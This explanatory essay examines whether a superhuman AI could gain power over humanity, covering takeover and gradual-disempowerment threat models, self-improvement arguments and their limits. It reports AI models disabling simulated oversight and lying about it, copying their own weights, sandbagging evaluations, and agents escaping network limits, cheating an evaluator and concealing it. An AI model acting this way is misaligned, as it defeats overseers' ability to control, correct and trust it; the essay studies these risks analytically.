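# How a superhuman AI could gain power over humanity, and whether it could rely on destroying humanity

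## What it means for an AI to have power over humanity

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one, but people have worried that they might lose control of such a machine for about as long as computing has existed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

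People often conflate two questions: whether a superintelligence that sought power over humanity could gain it, and whether destroying humanity would be a dependable way to gain or keep that power. Even if it could gain power, the second question would remain open, because the AI might need living people or find them easier to rule or ignore than to kill. Both questions assume that a superintelligence would seek power, and researchers disagree about whether it would.

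### Power to and power over

The word "power" has at least two meanings, and arguments about AI go wrong when they switch between them. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes "power to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, from "power over", the capacity to make others do what they would not otherwise have done. A lone sailor with a good boat, for example, has plenty of "power to" but no "power over" anyone.

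Suppose that a hospital runs an AI that designs drugs, and that the AI finds a cure for a cancer. It can now do something that nobody could do before. If the cure earns money and the hospital spends the money on more computers, the AI will be able to do more still. The patients have gained as well, because they live longer and can do more with their lives. The hospital's managers can switch the system off tomorrow, or set it to other work. Abilities have grown on all sides and nobody has lost control of anything. (Bales makes the same point with a human researcher in place of the AI.)

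Even if advanced AI gains a great deal of power, that does not by itself show that people will lose theirs. The argument that they must lose it assumes that one party's power is another's weakness. Bales points out that this is true only of "power over", and only where that power is illegitimate. A basketball coach who drills a consenting team for the players' own good has power over them without disempowering them. The claim that AI will gain power concerns "power to", so the argument needs a further step to connect the two, and Bales finds two candidates.

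An AI might seek control of people because their labour is useful to it, or because free people could shut it down or build a rival. These motives could lead to control only if the AI's ability fell within a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A less capable AI could not subdue people, while a more capable one would gain little by controlling them, because it would do every job better than they could and have little to fear from them. If AI improves gradually, systems will presumably pass through the zone. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to subdue humanity may already be too capable to need or fear it.

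The other way for an AI to gain power over humanity is to take control of resources, and this power has no such upper limit. A new mining technique can give everyone more metal, but land and easily reached ores are finite, so people may lose what an AI takes. The AI would not need to give anyone orders. Someone who poisons a forest determines what later generations can do there without ever meeting them, and an AI that remade the physical world for its own purposes could similarly determine what humanity can do.

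Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that could result. Domination is subjection to illegitimate control. Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's say in where civilisation goes, and it is what most writers on the subject mainly have in mind. It can happen without the other two. Bales imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society on it, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in which humans have no say. Bales leaves somewhat open whether to call that disempowerment, which depends partly on how bad one thinks it would be.

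### Four outcomes

News coverage and conversation often use "doom" to mean any of at least four different outcomes. Some people mean literal extinction, as Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Others also include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to decide their collective future, even if they stay alive and comfortable. This could happen without an attack. Governments and firms could hand over one decision after another to AI until nobody could take them back, or a small group of people could use AI to exclude everyone else from decisions.

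Takeover is a narrower kind of disempowerment, in which AIs seize effectively all power over human civilisation, with or without violence. The slow handover disempowers people without any seizure. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI.

Civilisational collapse can leave nobody in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define irreversible collapse as the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable human civilisation, though humans may remain alive. The rebuilt society would not have to resemble the present one. A disaster from which people recovered over some centuries would therefore not count, however many it killed.

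Extinction is the death of every human being. A population that could no longer have children would be doomed without some technical remedy, but it would not yet be extinct.

Evidence for one of these outcomes does not by itself establish another, because they involve different steps. For an acute catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain that starts with a hazardous action by or through an AI. The action becomes a civilisation-scale catastrophe if it has serious effects in the world, the effects spread widely, and attempts to intervene fail. For extinction to follow, survival, adaptation and recovery must also fail among populations that live far apart and in very different circumstances. Each step needs its own argument. Proof that an AI could black out a continent would be substantial evidence for the early steps but very little evidence for the last. Evidence about permanent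 disempowerment may have nothing to do with weapons, because that outcome follows a different path, in which authority is transferred, people's ability to act erodes, and any realistic way back disappears.

The outcomes are still connected, because people who want humanity to continue make many important decisions today, and Bales notes that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard. So a good argument that takeover is likely should raise one's estimate of the probability of extinction. The size of the increase also depends on the probability that a takeover, if it happened, would kill everyone, which the argument does not establish. Multiplying that probability by the probability of takeover gives the probability that a takeover occurs and kills everyone.

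### Why an AI might seek power without hating anyone

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what a system will learn. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which this goes wrong. In the first, the goal that people specify is a poor stand-in for the one they meant. In one experiment, training an AI on human feedback about its answers made it better at convincing evaluators that it was right, but did not make its answers more accurate. In the second, the feedback is sound but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting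 the coin and going to that spot had earned identical rewards during training, so the researchers could not have told from the agent's training record which goal it had learned.

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to some other end, and a few such goals are useful for almost any end. An AI with the task of proving theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none after someone shuts it down. The same is true if its task is to make money or cure disease, so very different final goals may lead an AI to seek resources, continued operation and freedom from interference. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence. Bales reads it as fundamentally a claim about "power to", with "power over" people relevant only where controlling them, or taking what they need, would serve the goal. How much power is useful depends on the scope of the goal. A trading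 system that has to recommend within a minute whether to buy one stock has no use for the world's resources. A system that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, can always use more, and might treat even slight human interference as an obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the extreme case in 2008, in which an AI neither hates nor loves people but can use their atoms for something else.

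None of this makes power-seeking inevitable. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the argument depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI need not resist intervention. Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether people would radically lose power. They include the claims that some systems will have far-reaching goals, that people will fail to keep those goals compatible with human flourishing, that people will voluntarily give such systems substantial power, and that force will serve the systems better than peaceful cooperation. Disempowerment would not require all ten to be true. Bales grants that the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if the strong claims are true, but considers the existing arguments for those claims speculative. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

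### The dispute of September 2026

These distinctions mattered in September 2026, when an argument among AI researchers reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that the companies' safety work could not withstand competition, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

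Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote. He personally put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The two men disagreed less about the danger than about whether it was right to keep working at Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Many people took Hubinger's reply for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

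Other researchers joined in, but they did not all describe the same outcome. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without more robust alignment. In that event, he wrote, "most people could die". He was more confident about the loss of control than about mass death, and "most people" falls short of the extinction Hubinger was writing about. According to Axios, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who has long dismissed such fears, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

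### What present systems can and cannot do

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report concludes that current systems lack the capabilities.

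Laboratory tests had found early forms of several abilities that an AI would need to escape human control. Models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces) to new servers. Leading models had begun to recognise when they were being tested, and some deliberately scored lower when told that a high score would restrict their deployment. The behaviour was inconsistent outside such tests, and even in them it usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught it. Agents lost track of long tasks, adapted badly to surprises and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. A real loss of control would require many such abilities to work together over a long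 period, which no system then available could achieve. However, the length of task that agents could manage alone was doubling about every seven months.

Events soon tested part of that assessment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up, describes them in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July 2026, according to the brief, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*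 (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had now occurred together in a real system. The panel gave no probability or date for anything worse.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They have a point about the environment, and the panel itself drew the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Poor security explains why the agents could get out, but not why they cheated and tried to conceal it, which is the part that bears on misalignment. People stopped the agents, so the episode falls short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But the agents broke into real systems, whereas in February the evidence for such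 behaviour had come mostly from simulations.

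## How an AI could come to outmatch people

People stopped the AI agents that broke into company systems in mid-2026, but they might have failed if the agents had been far more capable, or if there had been hundreds of millions of them. These two possibilities give separate arguments that AI could outmatch humanity, one based on the quality of an AI's thinking and the other on the quantity. An objection that refutes one may not refute the other.

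### Better thinking

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI with "cognitive superpowers", which Holden Karnofsky lists in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. Such an AI can do its own research on building better AI, break into software across the world, manipulate people and make a lot of money quickly. It can plan better than people can and avoid any takeover attempt they might detect. It can also design weapons that are cheap and quick to build but strong enough to defeat armies. An AI would not need all these abilities at the start, because one good enough at AI research might acquire the rest.

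Nobody can say in advance how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, argues that this doesn't undermine the prediction that it would win. It compares the situation to an amateur playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. The amateur can predict that Carlsen will win but not which moves he will make, since anyone who could reliably predict his moves would play as well as he does.

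The comparison with chess holds only where there are enough possible strategies for the better player to find some that the other has missed. Two competent adults playing noughts and crosses will draw, however clever one of them is. AISafety.info acknowledges this but argues that the real world is complex enough for the comparison to hold. That seems right, but chess players also start with the same pieces and see the whole board. An AI might start with no money, no legal rights and little knowledge of what its opponents were doing, and an amateur with a queen and two rooks can beat a grandmaster who has only a king. The analogy shows that not knowing how an AI would win is no reason to think it couldn't, but it doesn't show how large a disadvantage better thinking can overcome.

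Better thinking can at least overcome greater numbers. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player alive, beat "the world" in a game where tens of thousands of people analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*).

The usual account of how an AI could get so far ahead comes from I. J. Good, who set it out in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than they could. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes Good and then gives Bostrom's later version, which fits in one line:

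rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is the effort that the next unit of improvement takes. While people do the research, optimisation power grows slowly, because skilled people are scarce. Once the AI does the research, optimisation power grows with the AI's own ability, and the pace of improvement depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it falls, growth is faster than exponential. Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI improves only by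 the same amount each year, and if recalcitrance rises faster, improvement slows down even though the AI is doing all the work.

### Greater numbers

Karnofsky thinks AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them were smarter than a capable person. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had just trained its first human-level AI could use the same computers to run an enormous number of copies.

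Karnofsky bases his numbers on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing such an AI would need. His example assumes that around 2036 somebody builds an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the same amount of computing could run about 300 million copies for a year each.

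Karnofsky estimates that this many copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. He treats this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had, until there were billions of them. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation over the internet.

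One reader asked whether the computing power would be available after training, since a company that rented its computers might have spent its whole budget by then. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for training as a gamble would probably pay the same amount again once the training had worked, and that computing keeps getting cheaper.

The same arithmetic gives a much smaller number for the AI of 2026. Companies reveal little about their largest training runs, so the inputs are partly estimates:

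- **Training:** MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly finished training by August 2022. They put growth in the largest runs at about 4.5 times a year. Four more years at that rate give 8.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of August 2026.
- **Size:** Assume that the developer followed a common rule of thumb and used 20 tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one) for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the model would have about 8.5 trillion parameters.
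- **Running:** Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter. Assume that a copy produces ten tokens a second, somewhat faster than a person talks. It then needs 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, which is close to Karnofsky's figure.

On these assumptions, the training budget would be enough to run about 1.6 million copies for a year. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with the same training budget that used a tenth as many would need a tenth as much compute to run.

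| | Training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for a year | Share of working-age people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 300 million | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10¹² | 80,000 | 0.002% |
| Leading model of 2026 | 8.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 million | 0.03% |
| The same, a tenth of the parameters per token | 8.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 16 million | 0.3% |

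The figure of ten tokens a second is the weakest assumption, because nobody knows how much AI text equals a second of human work. The result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way. It also doesn't account for copies running all year without sleep, which gives each one about four times the hours of a full-time employee. Even 16 million copies would be a tiny fraction of the human workforce, but they would outnumber the roughly ten million people who do research for a living.

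So one company's training run would not yet provide as many copies as Karnofsky's argument needs, and today's models cannot do everything that a remote worker can. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the population of AIs at a fixed level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year on the trends of early 2025, with a factor of ten coming from more efficient running and 2.5 from additional hardware. At that rate, 1.6 million copies would become a billion in two years. However, past growth is a poor guide to growth over long periods. Thorstad mentions a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

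Having many copies also helps AIs only if the copies work together. Another of Karnofsky's readers suggested that even a small difference in goals might break up an alliance between powerful AIs, and that their rivalry might give people time to react. Karnofsky thought AIs were reasonably likely to share many goals, because developers would train them in very similar ways, but he did not think this was clear. His reply is more convincing for copies of one model, which start out identical, than for models from rival companies. Most copies would also be busy with the work that people had given them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), points out that AIs' chance of taking power depends on the total amount of thinking they direct towards it. They would probably fail if this came to slightly more than the thinking of one John von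 Neumann, the great mathematician, and probably succeed if it came to that of a million human civilisations.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Both arguments assume that one or many AIs could use their intelligence to gain power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and object to any view of the future that treats it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). This objection would rule out the comparison, which AISafety.info also uses, between people facing a superintelligence and chimpanzees facing people.

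Narayanan and Kapoor split what people call intelligence into capability and power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today but far less power, because they lacked today's technology. An AI could likewise be very capable but have little power if people limited what it could do. In passages that the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes and summarises, Narayanan and Kapoor blame "the slippery concepts of 'intelligence' and 'superintelligence'" for confused thinking about the future. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

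Grace reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because other people's discoveries have accumulated and his society lets him use them. So an AI slightly cleverer than any person is unlikely to invent much better technology than a whole society can. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it.

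This is a good objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman AI would quickly overpower everyone, but a poor one to Karnofsky's argument, which is about a society of AIs. Those AIs could also read most of what humanity has written down, and Grace guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. But they might lack Bob's rights to own property, sign contracts and vote, and their owners might keep everything they earned. Here Grace agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that an AI's power would depend on what people allowed it to have.

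The objection is therefore partly a forecast about human behaviour. *AI as Normal Technology* is reassuring only if people choose to keep control and are able to. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to an interview in which Narayanan described a fairly near future where company heads could leave most of their big decisions to AI. An executive who approves whatever the AI recommends has formal control of the company but little real control. The next two sections cover how people might hand over power in this way and how an AI might take the power they withheld.

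Grace also doubts that intelligence is much of an advantage even among those who have equal rights. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. One objection is that people are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace responds that the gap between the best and worst chess players is about as wide as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. That is a fair response, but a clever person cannot make a million copies of himself or rebuild his own brain, and both arguments about AI depend on abilities of that kind. Laws also protect other people's property and votes from clever people. An AI would face the same laws at first, so the comparison is better evidence about its early prospects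 than about what would happen once it could evade them.

On some tasks, an AI could do little better than people already do. Nobody can forecast the weather very far ahead, because small errors grow too fast. In contests between people, both sides may get better AI, so brilliant prosecutors would face brilliant defence lawyers and verdicts would change little. Grace argues that AI agents should be compared with people who use AI as a tool, and people with good tools may not fall far behind. This could protect humanity well if the tools were trustworthy. In Karnofsky's scenario they are not, because the AIs that people rely on for defence have joined the other side.

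Grace's broadest objection is that the same reasoning would make corporations a similar threat. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual, yet people more or less keep them in check. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who may refuse to go along with a plan to ruin everyone. Grace accepts that such differences may exist, but says the argument about AI then has to include them. The most important difference seems to be that an AI-run enterprise could use copies of the AI as its staff.

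### Limits on self-improvement

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but doubts that this would lead to what Good and Bostrom expect, a long period of accelerating growth that leaves AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such growth would be so unusual that Thorstad wants strong evidence for it, and finds the evidence weak. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers claims that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers points to Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than most people and produced the computer, while most people would have produced nothing. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than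 Turing and still could not have done the same.

In most fields, ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteen-fold, and companies compensated with vastly more staff and money. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first, so even a better angler has fewer fish left to catch. In Bostrom's terms, this is rising recalcitrance, meaning that the same effort produces less improvement.

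MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and ask how fast it happens. If each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of AI software, and continues to do so, progress can keep accelerating. If it falls short, the acceleration dies out. For example, the first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the second, but the second might improve the third only 1.5-fold. The Xerox 914, an early office photocopier, must have slightly sped up Xerox's research into better photocopiers, but no dramatic acceleration followed. Studies of several kinds of software suggest that doubling the effort has usually more than doubled performance or efficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore estimate a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would keep accelerating. Thorstad could draw some support from that estimate, since it comes from writers who think a technological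 explosion is likely.

The slowest step also limits the whole process. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly but could not speed up the remaining tenth, the project would go only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be waiting for an experiment to finish. In medicine, it might be a trial that has to follow patients for years. New chips need mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build.

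MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AIs could plan experiments very carefully, learn more from existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. Mathematics and computer science could also advance quickly even if medicine lagged behind. Even a tenfold speed-up would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They calculate that this would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold.

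That apparently comfortable margin depends on how well thinking can replace everything else. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic model, in which extra researchers help less and less because the remaining work has to happen in sequence. The ten-million-fold increase then gives only slightly more than a tenfold speed-up, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once they also allow for ideas getting harder to find. An AI that wanted an advantage over people could concentrate on fields where thought is the main constraint, such as software, but it would still have to wait for factories.

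Computing power and data may also run short. As of 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before they met limits on electricity, chips, training data or other inputs. The 2026 model in the calculation above would already need some 170 trillion tokens of data. But people become competent with far less data, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, very roughly, that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does. If that is even approximately right, better methods could produce large gains from existing computers.

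Thorstad's last doubt is that more computing may not bring much more intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing have brought linear gains. This is less discouraging for contests than for weather prediction, because steady gains in rating soon make the result of a match close to certain. In chess, a player with a lead of 400 rating points should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores, and a player with a lead of 800 should score about a hundred.

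These doubts count heavily against an AI becoming a thousand times more intelligent than people within months, but much less against one becoming moderately better than the best people at most things. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to modest steps beyond current knowledge, and Karnofsky's argument doesn't require AI to exceed human ability.

### How much AI research AI already does

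The self-improvement loop starts in earnest only when AI does most of the work of improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that AI agents in the company's research division worked fewer hours than the staff before June 2026, but 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

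However, hours are a poor measure of contribution. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over six months, people also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had more computing power, so the agents may not account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects, as Thorstad would, that overall progress will lag behind such figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck and computing power is another constraint.

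A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often agents finished tasks with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

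Doubling in seven months is fast, but AI's level is well below what public tests had led people to expect. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. One possible reason is that real research is messier than a test with a clear answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds another, having found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check the answers automatically. Much of AI research is programming, but researchers must also choose which ideas to pursue, and nobody can check those choices quickly.

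Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Narayanan stresses the gap between a capable model and a useful product, and in most industries that gap may delay AI's effects for years. But inside OpenAI, agents went from doing less work than the researchers to doing three times as much within about a summer. This shift matters more for self-improvement than how quickly AI spreads through the rest of the economy.

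OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement. For now, people can interrupt the process. In July 2026, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. When it tightened the rules for its most capable type of model in August, that type's use of computing power in such training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers' increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

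## Power that people hand over

In July 2026 OpenAI could pause part of its training for two weeks, because people still ran the company and could accept the delay. A company that had given AI most of its decisions might not survive such a pause. If most companies and governments were in that position, AI would have power over people without having attacked anyone.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could hand power to AI through many small decisions that each look sensible. As AI gradually replaced human work and judgement, people would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without any AI wanting it, but an AI that did want power could use the same process by being helpful and waiting. The two cases might look alike from outside for years, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

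### How a decision becomes hard to take back

Suppose 1,000 people at an insurance company set prices and decide which claims to pay. The company brings in an AI that drafts each decision for a person to approve. The drafts are nearly always right, so after a year the staff check only one claim in twenty. The directors could still cancel the arrangement at any time and would lose only money.

Then rival insurers stop checking altogether and charge less, and the company starts to lose customers. It can copy its rivals or shrink. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure in most fields, because whoever insists on human judgement pays more for slower work. A regulator could protect human review by law, but it faces similar pressures, because it receives more documents than its staff can read and its government worries about falling behind other countries.

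So the company follows and stops replacing staff who retire or find other jobs. If 15% leave each year, about 200 remain after ten years. If the directors then stop trusting the AI and switch it off, the remaining staff can handle only a fifth of the claims. If each of them can train one newcomer a year, the department doubles each year and is back to full strength in the third year. By then it has a backlog equal to about 1.6 years of claims, and customers who were waiting for payment after a house fire have moved to other insurers.

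The directors would have lost the ability to run the department without the AI long before that. If overtime and temporary staff could make up for the loss of a quarter of the staff, the department would shrink past that point within two years of the hiring freeze. The directors would still have all their legal powers then, and nobody would describe the AI as being in charge. People might lose the necessary skills even sooner, since those who only approve decisions get out of practice at making them.

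An industry can go back to human workers even after a single company no longer can. A government could order every insurer to rebuild its human departments over ten years, and none would lose customers to the others. This would not work if the government could not or would not give the order, or if the work had become too complicated for people. For example, an AI might write a different contract for each customer, with thousands of conditions that only another AI could apply. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano imagines a takeover in a world like this, where very few people understand the most important fields.

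### How far delegation has gone

Like the insurer, though to a lesser extent, OpenAI's research division has come to depend on AI agents, which now work more hours than its staff. When the company restricted its most capable type of model in August 2026, researchers shifted the work they took from it largely to another AI. Switching models is a safeguard if only one model is untrustworthy, but it does not reduce a company's dependence on AI. OpenAI builds these agents and knows them better than any customer does, so it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary firm or ministry has delegated.

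In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect a race between the United States and China to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Some states might then let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several nations have given assurances that seem to rule this out, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state that was falling behind might find the idea attractive.

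Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might decide more rationally than people do, but they fear that leaders would trust it too much in a crisis and overlook its weaknesses, such as how easily an adversary can manipulate it. They argue more from incentives than from a record of decisions that armed forces have already handed over. Still, their argument shows that authority could become merely formal much faster in war than in insurance. An officer who has one minute to overrule a recommendation, and no other source of information, is already in the position that the insurer's directors took years to reach.

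### Drift without a plan

Paul Christiano, whose fears about losing control of superintelligence drew attention in 2026, had described much of this in *What failure looks like* (2019), which rejects the usual picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. It begins with the problem that some goals are harder to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and count which ones work, but nobody can find out by trial and error whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expects AI to make people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, and to do less for the goals they actually care about.

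The insurer might tell its AI to reduce complaints, for instance. The AI finds that a certain style of rejection letter makes people give up, so complaints fall and the directors see an improvement. Christiano expects similar failures throughout society. Police forces would lower reported crime by hiding their failures, and advisers would persuade investors that their money was changing the world. For a while people could notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually that job would become too complex for them, and they would give it to AI systems with measurable targets of their own. Christiano thinks people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a time.

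Kulveit and colleagues add an account of why institutions serve people in the first place. People vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate, and a company needs workers. This dependence protects people even when they don't use it deliberately, and it is easy to overlook because no modern society has been without it. The argument then runs as follows:

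1. Institutions serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people make choices and partly because institutions need human work.
3. AI that replaces the work removes the dependence and makes the choices matter less.
4. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI will make them better at it.
5. Failures spread. A company that no longer needs people can use its wealth to change the law, and the new law can make it wealthier.
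6. If many institutions drift in the same direction, people end up unable to command resources or influence events.

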